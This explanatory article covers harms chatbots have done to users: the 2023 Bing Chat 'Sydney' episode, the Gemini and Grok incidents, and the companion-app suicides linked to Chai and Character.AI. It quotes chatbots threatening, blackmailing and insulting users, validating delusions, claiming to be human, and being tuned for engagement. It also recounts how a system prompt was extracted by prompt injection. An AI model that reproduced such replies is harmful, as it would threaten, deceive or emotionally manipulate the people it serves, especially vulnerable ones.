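# Harms of conversational AI to individual users: abusive replies, delusions and suicide

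## How chatbots are built and released, and what harms are reported

A chatbot is a computer program that carries on a conversation in ordinary language. The chatbots that most people now use, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, write their replies with a large language model, a program trained on text to predict the next words. People use them to look things up, draft letters and write software, and some talk to them about their lives. Since early 2023, users, relatives, doctors and lawyers have described conversations that went badly for the user. Some users received insults or threats. Others came to hold a false belief that they could not give up, or discussed suicide with a chatbot before they died.

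OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from late September. In the United States, 24% of adults used chatbots daily in February 2026 and 51% did not use them at all, according to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026). Most of this use is not for emotional support. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults, one in ten reported turning to chatbots for that purpose. Such use is more common among young people. *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026), a literature review for psychiatrists, cites a nationally representative survey from November 2025 in which 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice at least once.

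### From language model to chatbot

To build a chatbot, developers first gather an immense number of text examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and some harmful material, and train a model to predict how each passage continues. The company chooses which text to include in the training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a base model. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so if the input is the opening of a quarrel, the most likely continuation may well be more of the quarrel.

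A chatbot writes a reply one word fragment at a time. The model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. This repeats until the reply is complete. The same message can therefore get different replies.

The company next uses preference training to make the model produce more of the replies that people rate highly. In a common version, raters compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the language model towards replies that the second model scores highly. The company decides who the raters are, what instructions they get and how much weight to give a pleasant tone relative to accuracy. Raters tend to like agreement, which is one source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user whether or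 not the user is right. In a study that Bengio and colleagues describe, language models trained to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating incorrect beliefs or offering unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on standard tests as their more reliable counterparts, so a company that looked only at those tests would have missed the change.

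The language model is only one part of the product. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. This software includes the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places before the user's first message and that the user may never see. The system prompt can set a persona, meaning a name, a manner and a role, so the same model can appear as a maths tutor, an airline's help desk or a jealous girlfriend. Some services let users write the persona, within the company's limits.

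A language model itself stores nothing between replies. At every turn (one user message and the chatbot's reply to it), the software feeds in the system prompt, the conversation so far and the new message, and the model predicts a reply from all of it. The next reply is therefore based partly on the user's earlier claims and any earlier replies that agreed with them. The text the model can take into account at once is its context window. When a conversation outgrows this window, the software has to cut or summarise the oldest part. The company decides how long a session may run and whether anything interrupts it.

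When a chatbot has memory, opening a new chat no longer clears earlier conversations. The software stores notes about the user or searches old chats, then inserts what it finds into the new chat's context window. The company decides what the software stores and whether memory is on by default.

Many companies also put filters around the model, often classifiers, which are programs that label messages, for example as showing suicidal intent. Depending on the label, the system can block a reply, show a crisis line number or send the conversation to a human reviewer. The company sets the threshold. A lax filter misses people in danger, while a strict one interrupts people who wanted to talk. In a study that Kahlon and colleagues summarise, some interviewees felt rejected by such interruptions at their lowest point, and one interviewee began to self-censor.

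A chatbot's persona, memory, session length, age limits, release date and price are deployment choices, meaning the company's decisions about how a model reaches the public. On price, OpenAI says in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that advertising helps keep a free version of ChatGPT available. Companies keep changing chatbots after release, so an investigator who tries to repeat a conversation from the previous year may find that the product behaves differently. Responsibility can also be divided, because a small firm can write a persona for a model whose preference training was done by another company.

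### Assistants and companions

General assistants, such as ChatGPT, are chatbots offered as tools for many tasks. Companion chatbots, such as those on Replika and Character.AI, are offered as friends, partners or characters. According to Bengio and colleagues, some companion services have tens of millions of users. In a survey of 404 regular users that they reproduce, the most common reasons for continuing were enjoyment and curiosity, ahead of passing the time, reducing stress and seeking companionship.

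The company draws this line, but users do not always keep to it. Bengio and colleagues note that people sometimes form a bond with an assistant they opened for work. In a Pew survey, only 4% of American adults said they use chatbots for companionship (The Next Web, 2026), while 10% said they use them for emotional support. The share who get emotional support rises to a fifth among adults under 30, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Much of that support probably comes from general assistants, though the figures do not separate the products.

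This sort of attachment is much older than language models. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a program called ELIZA, whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA looked for keywords in the user's sentence, swapped "I" for "you" and "my" for "your", and put the result into a template. A user who typed that she was unhappy might be asked about being unhappy. If ELIZA found no keyword, it printed a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or returned to an earlier remark. It had no model of the world and nothing resembling understanding.

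Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build ELIZA for months and knew what it was. After a few exchanges with the program, she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum told the story ten years later in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, where he wrote that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "delusional thinking" in normal people. The story is one man's recollection of one user, but it shows that a person can want privacy with a program even when she knows how it works. ELIZA could do little more than repeat users' own words back to them, whereas a modern chatbot can add new detail to what a user has said and, if it has memory, return to the subject a month later.

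### Four kinds of harm

The reported harms fall into four groups.

- Hostile replies aimed at the user: in February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat insulted and threatened some of the people who were trying it out.
- Validation of delusions: a 26-year-old American woman believed that she could communicate with her dead brother, and a chatbot's replies assured her that she was not crazy, in a case report that Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, summarise.
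- Bad responses to suicidal users: a Belgian man died by suicide in 2023 after weeks of conversation with a companion chatbot named Eliza, and his widow said that without it he would still be alive.
- Emotional dependence, which is reliance on a chatbot for emotional needs that crowds out other people or daily life: OpenAI found possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of the users active in a given week, according to Bengio and colleagues.

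One conversation can contain several of these harms, and some are harder to see in the messages than others. A threat is visible in a single reply. Validation tends to build up over many turns, and each reply may look merely polite on its own. Dependence may not show in the messages at all, because the sign is what the user has stopped doing elsewhere.

Chatbots often fail suicidal users by misjudging questions of intermediate risk. Bengio and colleagues describe an evaluation in which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all reliably refused the most dangerous questions and answered the least risky ones, but their replies diverged on the questions in between.

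### Delusion, psychosis and "AI psychosis"

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite contrary evidence. Someone who accepts a chatbot's wrong answer but drops it when a friend objects is only mistaken. Psychosis is a clinical state of lost contact with reality, which may include delusions, hallucinations (seeing or hearing things that are not there) and disorganised thought. Engineers also use "hallucination" for a plausible but false statement generated by a language model. Weizenbaum used "delusional thinking" to mean the impression that ELIZA understood, not a symptom of illness.

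The press calls the reported cases "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis, and many researchers avoid the phrase. One reason is that the accounts so far feature delusions far more often than hallucinations or disorganised thought, as Olisaeloka and colleagues observe, so "psychosis" doesn't describe many of them well. Another is that the phrase makes AI sound like the cause. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it equally plausible that a person who is already becoming ill could start to spend whole nights with a chatbot, and that the conversations could then make the illness worse. They still use the phrase as a provisional label that doctors, researchers and the public already recognise.

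Kahlon and colleagues use "AI-associated psychosis" to mean only that symptoms began or worsened while the person was using a chatbot. The term "AI-associated delusions" is narrower and fits the reported cases better. It covers delusions that began or worsened during heavy chatbot use, whether or not the chatbot caused them.

### Kinds of evidence

A transcript is the best record of what a chatbot wrote. If it is genuine and complete, it shows whether the chatbot threatened or reassured the user. Screenshots are often incomplete and hard to check. Even a full log usually lacks the system prompt and stored memories, so a reader cannot tell how much of a reply came from the persona or from an earlier chat. Replies to the same message also vary, so a transcript cannot show how often that message would get a harmful reply.

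Relatives' testimony describes what happened outside the conversations, such as lost sleep, a lost job or a broken friendship. They give it afterwards, often in grief, and many knew little about the conversations at the time. In the survey of 12- to 21-year-olds that Kahlon and colleagues cite, 63.3% of those who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told nobody.

The complaint in a lawsuit may quote real transcripts, but the plaintiff's lawyers pick the passages, and its allegations about cause stay unproven until a court has tested them. Medical journals can repeat such allegations. Olisaeloka and colleagues, for example, describe a man with no previous psychiatric diagnosis who used ChatGPT for his son's assignment and over three weeks became convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. Their source is a CTV News story about the man's lawsuit against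 OpenAI, so this is the plaintiff's account and not a clinical finding.

In a case report, a clinician describes a patient, sometimes with access to the chat logs. This is stronger evidence about the patient's state of mind, but still weak evidence about cause. The woman who believed that she could reach her brother had also gone without sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant, either of which can contribute to psychosis. Kahlon and colleagues cite a 2026 review in the journal *Psychiatric Services* that gathered 26 apparent cases of psychosis during heavy chatbot use, but they caution that such a collection cannot establish incidence, prevalence or causality. Among more than a billion weekly users, some will become psychotic or die by suicide in a week when they also happened to use a chatbot. A count of cases therefore means little without the base rate, which is how often the outcome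 occurs in the population anyway.

Self-selected surveys, whose respondents volunteer, can reveal experiences that nobody had thought to ask about, but not how common those experiences are. They may overstate harm because people with dramatic stories are keener to answer, or understate it because those who suffered most are unable or unwilling to. Kahlon and colleagues describe interviews with 19 people who used chatbots for mental health support and found the experience positive overall, but these interviews provide little information about people who gave up on chatbots. A representative sample like Pew's can be used to estimate how common an experience is in the population, but not to identify its causes. In a survey of 20,847 American adults that Kahlon and colleagues also cite, more frequent AI use was associated with a roughly 30% greater risk of moderate depression. AI use may have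 lowered people's mood, or people in low mood may have turned to AI.

Of the evidence here, only experiments can isolate a cause, and researchers run two kinds. In the first, they repeatedly send scripted messages to a chatbot and grade the replies. This measures how often a model fails under set conditions, but it involves no real users, and a short script may not resemble a month of nightly conversation. In the second, they randomly assign people to different chatbots, or to none, and compare how they fare. Researchers cannot ethically expose suicidal or psychotic people to a product they expect to hurt them, so these trials tend to measure milder outcomes such as loneliness. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health problem, but they also found that systematic studies were lacking and that independent researchers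 had little access to real conversations.

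## Hostile replies after launch: Bing Chat in 2023

In February 2023 Microsoft let a limited group of testers try a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot that answered questions using a language model and live search results. Within ten days the chatbot, Bing Chat, had insulted and threatened some testers and declared its love for a newspaper columnist. Outsiders know more about this case than about most hostile chatbot output because the columnist published the full transcript, other testers posted screenshots, and Microsoft gave several public explanations.

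Bing Chat used OpenAI's GPT-4, as Microsoft (2023) later confirmed, though early press reports had identified the model as GPT-3.5. OpenAI did not release GPT-4 to the public until March, so the testers were among the first people to talk to it.

### The complaint of November 2022

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a Bing chatbot called Sydney. Gupta wrote that it "became rude" after a comparison with a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, its reply included "You are irrelevant and doomed." *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023), an article in *Fortune*, reprinted part of the exchange. *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) quoted another reply from the same thread: "I do not learn or change from your feedback."

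A second forum user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The Microsoft representative who answered was unsure what the complaint was about and asked whether it concerned Bing (Matsakis, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, 2023).

*Fortune* could not verify the replies, and Microsoft did not comment on them. The best evidence that they are genuine is their date, three months before the press began printing similar replies that Gupta could have imitated. Microsoft did confirm that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature "based on earlier models" that it had begun testing in India in late 2020.

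### From the launch to the turn caps

Microsoft launched the new Bing on 7 February 2023, with a waitlist. The next day Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got the chatbot to print its system prompt, which contained Microsoft's rules for it. Liu used a prompt injection, a message worded so that the model follows it instead of the company's instructions. Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, then obtained the rules too and posted a screenshot of them on Twitter, as TIME reported in *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter*. The rules addressed the chatbot as Sydney and told it not to disclose that name. On 14 February Microsoft confirmed that the rules were genuine.

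By 13 February users were sharing stranger exchanges. In one, a user asked where to see the new *Avatar* film, and the chatbot insisted that it was still 2022 and the film was not out yet. When the user pointed out that a phone showed 2023, the chatbot suggested that the phone had a virus, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (2023). It wrote, "You have not been a good user," which Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* (2023) also quotes.

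Five days after posting the rules, von Hagen asked the chatbot what it knew about him. It listed correct personal details from the web and called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". His tweet about the exchange, kept in the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reports about AI failures), also quotes the chatbot as saying, "My rules are more important than not harming you." In another exchange, reported in Fox Business' *Microsoft AI chatbot threatens to expose personal info*, the chatbot accused him and Liu of hacking its prompt.

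The philosopher Seth Lazar recorded his screen as a message from Bing Chat appeared and then vanished. It read in part, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you." Bing Chat could search the web and write text, but it had no way to carry out such threats.

On the evening of 14 February, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, talked to the chatbot for more than two hours. Roose (2023) acknowledged in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* that he had pushed it on purpose. He asked about its codename and rules, then introduced Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the personality a person hides. He asked the chatbot to describe its own and to be "as unfiltered as possible". It wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free and alive.

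Roose next asked what destructive acts this shadow self might enjoy. A safety filter deleted the answer while the chatbot was still writing it. He rephrased the question as a hypothetical and got a list that included hacking, scams and spreading misinformation. When he pressed for something more extreme, he triggered the filter again. The chatbot then asked to change the subject, called him "pushy and manipulative" and told him to go away. He apologised, and its tone immediately became friendly.

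About an hour in, after Roose had written that he trusted and liked it, the chatbot offered to tell him a secret. It wrote that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. It kept returning to this for much of the next hour. It told him, "You're married, but you don't love your spouse." He objected that he and his wife had just had a lovely Valentine's Day dinner, and it replied that the dinner had been boring. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave sensible advice and then returned to the subject of love.

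The next day the chatbot accused Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press, of lying about it. According to his article *Is Bing too belligerent?*, it complained about earlier news coverage of its mistakes, denied the mistakes and threatened to expose him for spreading falsehoods. When he asked it to explain itself, it compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, mocked his height, face and teeth, and claimed to have evidence linking him to a murder in the 1990s. Asked later for comment, it wrote that it did not recall the conversation and that the comparison with Hitler sounded very unlikely. The new session did not contain the earlier conversation, so a chatbot without memory would not be expected to recall it.

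### Microsoft's account

Microsoft responded on 15 February with *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing. It wrote that 71% of testers had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs up, but that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft said this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages. It added that getting the model to reflect a user's tone in this way took a lot of prompting, so most people would not run into it.

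On 17 February Microsoft capped conversations at 5 turns a session and 50 a day. After the fifth turn the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the context. Microsoft wrote in the announcement, again headed *The new Bing & Edge*, that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. A spokesperson told *Fortune* that 90% had fewer than 15 (Prakash, 2023, *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*).

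If 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages, then one in ten had 15 or more, so long sessions were uncommon but not extremely rare. Microsoft did not say whether "messages" included the chatbot's replies. If it did, 15 questions would make about 30 messages, and the share of conversations that long would be between 1% and 10%. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR that the company had about a million testers by then, and that the bad cases were "literally a handful", according to WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023). Mehdi was counting known incidents. There must have been far more long conversations than that, so most of them either went well or went unreported.

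Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing and Edge*, a post of 21 February, that its internal testing would not typically turn up such "long and intricate" sessions, and that it had opened the preview to find unusual uses like these. By then many testers were asking for longer chats. Microsoft raised the caps to 6 turns a session and 60 a day, then to 10 and 120, and then to 15 and 150 (Windows Central, *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*). By 1 June they stood at 30 and 300 (Windows Central, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*, 2023). In September Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, wrote that nobody reached 30, and that the limit now served mainly to slow down automated use and remind people to start a new chat (OnMSFT, 2023).

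Microsoft also changed the chatbot's behaviour. When users asked about its feelings or about Sydney, Bing Chat began to reply that it preferred not to continue the conversation. Microsoft's release notes also mention a fix for behaviour that had made replies seem "defensive or adversarial". Because these changes and the caps came within weeks of each other, people outside the company cannot tell how much the shorter sessions helped.

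Session length did not fully explain the hostile replies either. O'Brien got defensive replies after a handful of questions. According to 91mobiles (2023), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord shared a threatening exchange between von Hagen and the chatbot and called it "a short conversation". Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that the length and range of their chat might have contributed to the odd replies, but said he did not know why the chatbot had declared its love. The explanations below draw on transcripts, executives' remarks and later reporting, and several could be true at once.

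### Tone carried over from earlier messages

A language model continues the text in its context window, so an angry message makes an angry reply more likely, and a few emotional replies make further ones more likely. Microsoft confirmed that the user's tone affects the reply. Scott described something close to the second effect when he told Roose that teasing a model down a "hallucinatory path" takes it further and further from reality.

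Roose's transcript fits well with the explanation that the chatbot continued patterns already in the conversation. Its first replies are polite and contain little emotion beyond the emoji. When Roose asked how it would feel to see the Northern Lights, it answered in a run of short, nearly identical sentences about feelings. It used the same pattern for the wishes of its shadow self ("I want to be free. I want to be independent.") and again when the subject changed to the people who had built it. Midway through the conversation, it ended a reply by asking whether he believed, trusted and liked it, and it repeated those three questions word for word in the last exchange. The explanation also fits the chatbot's return to declarations of love after Roose asked for help buying a rake, since an hour of love talk was still in the context.

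This mechanism explains escalation better than it explains the first hostile reply. The *Avatar* user only wanted to find a cinema, and correcting the chatbot about the year was a mild form of disagreement. Something else must have made a hostile reply to that correction likely.

### A persona with secret rules

The system prompt may have supplied part of that. It gave the chatbot a name, a role and a list of rules, and told it to keep the name secret. In the transcript with Roose, the chatbot described its rules as "confidential and permanent". Characters in fiction often guard a secret and turn hostile when somebody reveals it, so a model that continues such a story might well write a threat.

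Microsoft confirmed the rules and the codename, but did not say that they caused the hostility. That link is inferred from the replies. It is strongest for von Hagen, because the chatbot treated his publishing of the rules as an offence and accused him of threatening its "confidentiality". Roose also began by asking about the codename and the rules, and when the chatbot declared its love for him, it also told him its secret, "I'm Sydney".

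According to the chatbot's replies to Roose, its rules were meant to make it helpful, positive and engaging. They did not call for threats. The *Avatar* quarrel and most of the insults to O'Brien also had nothing to do with a secret name. The persona probably shaped what the chatbot wrote in some conversations, but it probably wasn't necessary for hostility in general.

### Press coverage in the search results

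Bing Chat could search the web and add the results to its context window. This was the product's main purpose, since it let the chatbot answer questions about recent events. It also meant that when a user asked about someone who had criticised Bing, the search could bring that criticism into the conversation.

Von Hagen's case is the clearest example. He asked what the chatbot knew about him, and the answer drew on his own tweets about its rules. Ord described the same exchange, saying that the chatbot looked through a user's tweets and then threatened revenge. In O'Brien's conversation, the chatbot complained about press coverage of its mistakes. On 14 February the technology site Ars Technica reported in a headline that Bing Chat "loses its mind" when fed one of the site's articles about it. *Notes from Bing Chat* (Willison, 2024) lists the headline in a timeline of the launch. Each new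 story about a hostile reply could then turn up in the chatbot's searches during the next conversation.

Roose's transcript may show the same process on a smaller scale. When he mentioned that the press had reported the codename, the chatbot replied that hackers had tricked it into revealing its instructions. Roose had not mentioned hackers and the detail was accurate, so it probably came from a search, although the transcript does not show one at that point.

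Microsoft did not offer this explanation in its February posts. The explanation is well supported where the replies mention tweets or articles, but it does not account for all the hostility. Gupta complained in November 2022, when there was no press coverage of Sydney for the chatbot to find.

### Less preference training than ChatGPT

ChatGPT also used an OpenAI model but rarely insulted anyone. O'Brien noted that it usually declined or dodged provocative questions. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, told him it was "utterly bizarre that Microsoft decided to remove those guardrails", given how well OpenAI had filtered ChatGPT's output.

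Narayanan assumed that Microsoft had removed safeguards from the model. Other observers suspected that the safeguards had never been there, because Microsoft had received an early version of GPT-4 before OpenAI finished its preference training. The effect would be similar in either case, since a model with little preference training behaves more like a base model and continues a hostile exchange.

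Later reporting gives this some support. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against putting GPT-4 into Bing without further training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. OpenAI added GPT-4 to ChatGPT in March 2023 and no comparable wave of insults followed, which suggests that the problem was Bing Chat's training or set-up rather than the model's basic abilities. But Microsoft's February posts do not discuss preference training, and comparing two products with different system prompts cannot isolate its effect. Insufficient preference training is a plausible explanation for why so little provocation was enough, but the direct evidence comes from anonymous sources.

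### A hurried release despite warnings

Haste could explain why the public saw these replies before Microsoft had dealt with them, but it cannot by itself make a model write a threat.

Two warnings came before the launch. Gupta's complaint sat on Microsoft's own forum for more than two months. Parakhin nevertheless wrote on 19 February that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Matsakis reported that he later acknowledged his team had missed some cases. The other warning came from OpenAI, which urged Microsoft to slow down, according to the *Journal*'s account as summarised in TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*.

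Jordi Ribas, a vice president for Bing, told O'Brien that Microsoft had obtained the OpenAI technology more than a year earlier but had held it back because it was not accurate enough for search. Even in November 2022, Ribas said, it "still was not at the level that we needed". Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that researchers, engineers and policy experts had studied the possible harms before release.

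The testers may have been looking for other faults. A reader of a newsletter by Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, posted what appears to be a fuller version of Parakhin's message. In it, Parakhin called the hostile conversations "a genuine surprise" and said the team had concentrated on accuracy, security and "RAI issues", meaning responsible AI. That agrees with Ribas's account, in which the worry was wrong answers, and with Microsoft's statement that its staff did not usually hold such long conversations.

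In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz made a more serious allegation in *The New Yorker*, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. They reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the approval of a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Microsoft had told the British government in a 2023 submission that this board reviewed GPT-4. Both statements can be true if the review came after the Indian test. If Farrow and Marantz are right, Gupta may have been talking to an early GPT-4, even though Microsoft described the Indian tests as involving "earlier models". In that case, the complaint was a warning about nearly the same system that Microsoft launched in February.

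Critics and the company also disagree about how much a laboratory could have found. Scott told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab", and Mehdi said that Microsoft did not regret the release. Narayanan accepted that a company cannot try to anticipate every conversation without a competitor overtaking it, but he thought Microsoft had released Bing Chat irresponsibly. Gupta's post weakens Scott's claim, because an ordinary user had already found the problem in an earlier test and Microsoft could have learned of it by reading its own forum.

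### What happened to the users

The documented harm was distress and alarm. Roose wrote that he had trouble sleeping after the conversation. O'Brien told NPR that a person could understand how the chatbot worked and still be "deeply unsettled" by what it wrote. Both men were upset even though they knew they were talking to a program without feelings. Von Hagen did not feel at risk from Bing, whose abilities were limited, but said he was scared of what later systems might do. Gupta expressed anger at the chatbot in the forum post but did not describe any later effects of the exchange.

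None of these accounts mentions a psychiatric diagnosis, self-harm or medical treatment. The false murder accusation against O'Brien could have damaged his reputation if the chatbot had shown it to other people, but he received it himself and published it as an example of the problem. The chatbot's messages are better documented than their effects, because Roose released a full transcript and Lazar a screen recording, while the distress is known only from what the users said in interviews and articles.

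The people who reported these replies were mostly journalists, students and academics, and several were deliberately testing the product. They could close the window and had colleagues to discuss the replies with. Their reactions are a poor guide to how a lonely, suicidal or psychotic person would have taken the same messages. Because these people chose to come forward, their accounts also cannot be used to estimate how common such distress was.

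### Tay, Gemini and Grok

Microsoft had already had a similar public failure with Tay, a chatbot that posted on Twitter. It released Tay on 23 March 2016 and took it offline within a day because of racist and sexist posts. Tay adapted to what users wrote to it, and some users set out to teach it abuse. As with Bing Chat, hostile input led to hostile output. But Tay could carry what it learned from one user into its replies to others, whereas Bing Chat had only the current conversation and whatever it found on the web. Tay's abuse also differed in that it mostly targeted groups of people. Scott called Tay a catalysing event for Microsoft, which had concluded that it had to solve such problems before the next release.

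Users can also supply a hostile persona. In February 2024, some users circulated a prompt that addressed Copilot (formerly Bing Chat) as a godlike intelligence that people had to worship. Copilot answered in character and threatened them. Microsoft said these users had deliberately bypassed its safety filters. The tone and persona in the context explain most of Copilot's replies, without reference to secret rules or press coverage.

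A message from Google's Gemini in November 2024 is much harder to explain. Vidhay Reddy, a graduate student in Michigan, was using Gemini for homework about older adults when it answered a routine question with a paragraph of abuse that ended, "Please die. Please." Reddy told CBS News that the message had scared him for more than a day. Google called the reply nonsensical and said that it broke the company's policies and that the company had acted to prevent similar ones.

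Readers noticed a likeness to Bing Chat. The *‘Bing Sydney AI’ directory*, a reading list on the writer Gwern's website, labels a copy of the conversation "Sydney ending". Yet the shared transcript contains no quarrel, no jealous persona and no articles about Gemini's faults. The session was long, which fits Microsoft's account, but it consisted of one dry homework question after another. The abusive reply may have occurred by chance. Preference training makes abuse very unlikely without ruling it out, so a few such replies may appear across an enormous number of conversations. That would explain why such a message is rare, but not why it came at that point, and Google has not published a fuller explanation.

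The hostile posts of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, are closer to the Bing case. For several hours in July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. When some users asked, it also described sexual violence against another user, whom it named. xAI blamed a change to the software around the model, live for 16 hours, that had restored old instructions for Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and not be afraid of offending people. As a result, Grok gave extremist replies to extremist posts. Microsoft had described Bing's tone-matching as unintended, whereas xAI had put it in Grok's system prompt. xAI removed the instructions and apologised.

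## Companion chatbots and emotional attachment: the Eliza and Character.AI deaths

Companion apps often sell characters that declare their love for the user, whereas Microsoft treated such declarations from Bing Chat as a fault to fix. Two deaths drew attention to companion apps. In early 2023 a Belgian man whom the press calls Pierre died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with Eliza, a character on the app Chai. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after about ten months on Character.AI. Both had grown attached to a character that wrote of love, and Pierre's widow and Sewell's mother each hold the chatbot responsible.

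### How attachment forms

A companion app usually starts from a persona that claims to have feelings. If a character writes that it missed the user, closing the app can feel like leaving someone behind. Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023) reported that the ready-made characters on Chai included a "possessive girlfriend". Users could also create their own characters by choosing a first message, some facts to remember and a prompt. ChatGPT and Google's Bard, by contrast, were trained not to present themselves as emotional beings.

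Chatbots can also turn romantic when nobody has asked them to. Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, filed the wrongful-death complaint *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024) in October 2024. It describes a test in which a Character.AI character, created with the instruction that she would never fall in love or kiss anyone, "kissed" the tester within a few exchanges. The complaint also alleges that many characters insist they are real people when a user asks. Garcia's side chose these examples, so they do not show how common such replies were.

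The companion is also always available, unlike a friend, who sleeps, gets bored or has problems of their own. *The New York Times* described Sewell's favourite character as a listener "who rarely broke character and always texted back", as quoted in The Week's *Teen suicide puts AI chatbots in the hot seat*. Companions also agree with users more readily than ordinary chatbots do, according to a Common Sense Media guide for parents that Fortune summarises. Common Sense Media considers teenagers with depression, anxiety or few friends to be among those most at risk, but these teenagers also have the most to gain from a patient listener.

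Emotional dependence can develop without a single harmful message. A lonely person talks to a companion chatbot and feels better. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites earlier research in which companions reduced loneliness because users felt heard. The next time the person is lonely, the app is the easiest relief, and time spent on it takes away from sleep, schoolwork or friendships. The person then needs the app more and has fewer people around who might notice a change.

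Some users describe this process themselves. For *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums about the dangers of AI and chatbot addiction, and used language models to sort posts by theme. They assigned 176 posts to addiction, dependency and displaced relationships, and another 153 to relapse and recovery. They give the first group as 14.85%, which implies a total of about 1,185 posts, roughly half of those collected. One user described being addicted for about a year during a period of isolation, which ended in guilt and shame after a disturbing reply. The posts show that some people recognise the dependence and struggle to stop, but these users chose to post, so the percentages do not apply to chatbot users in general.

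A company that has encouraged attachment can also cause distress by changing its product, even if the change is meant to make it safer. When the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, users reported reactions that resembled grief, according to research that De Freitas and colleagues cite.

Attachment becomes more dangerous when nothing checks what the app tells a distressed user. A friend who hears talk of suicide can phone a parent or a doctor, but a language model only writes the next reply unless the company has added a classifier or other safeguard. Chai added a crisis notice only after Pierre's death. Garcia alleges that Character.AI had no mechanism to protect her son or alert an adult.

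### Replies chosen to keep users talking

Chai also trained its system to pick the replies that kept people on the app. Its researchers described the method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), which appeared in March, the month the Belgian press reported Pierre's death. They began with GPT-J, an open-source language model with six billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used a version further trained on novels and other literature, because standard dialogue data had led to bland replies.

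This model wrote four candidate replies to each user message. A second, much smaller model, called a reward model, scored them, and the app showed the user only the highest-scoring one. Irvine and colleagues considered the human ratings used in ordinary preference training slow and expensive, so they labelled replies by what users did next. Their dataset contained 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a chatbot reply. In the version that brought back the most users, a reply counted as engaging if the user kept writing and did not press the button for a different answer.

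The reward model learned to estimate how likely that was:

R(r) = P(y = 1 | r, c)

Here r is the candidate reply, c is the conversation so far, and y is 1 if the reply turns out to be engaging. The formula has no term for whether the reply is true, kind or safe.

Irvine and colleagues then ran A/B tests, randomly assigning users to the app with or without the reward model. In a 30-day test with new users, they compared three training targets.

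| What the reward model predicted | Increase in average conversation length | Increase in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | 3.6% | 24.7% |
| Both | 16.8% | 30.3% |

In other tests, the method lengthened conversations by up to 70%. These increases are relative, so if 10 of every 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30% increase would make that 13.

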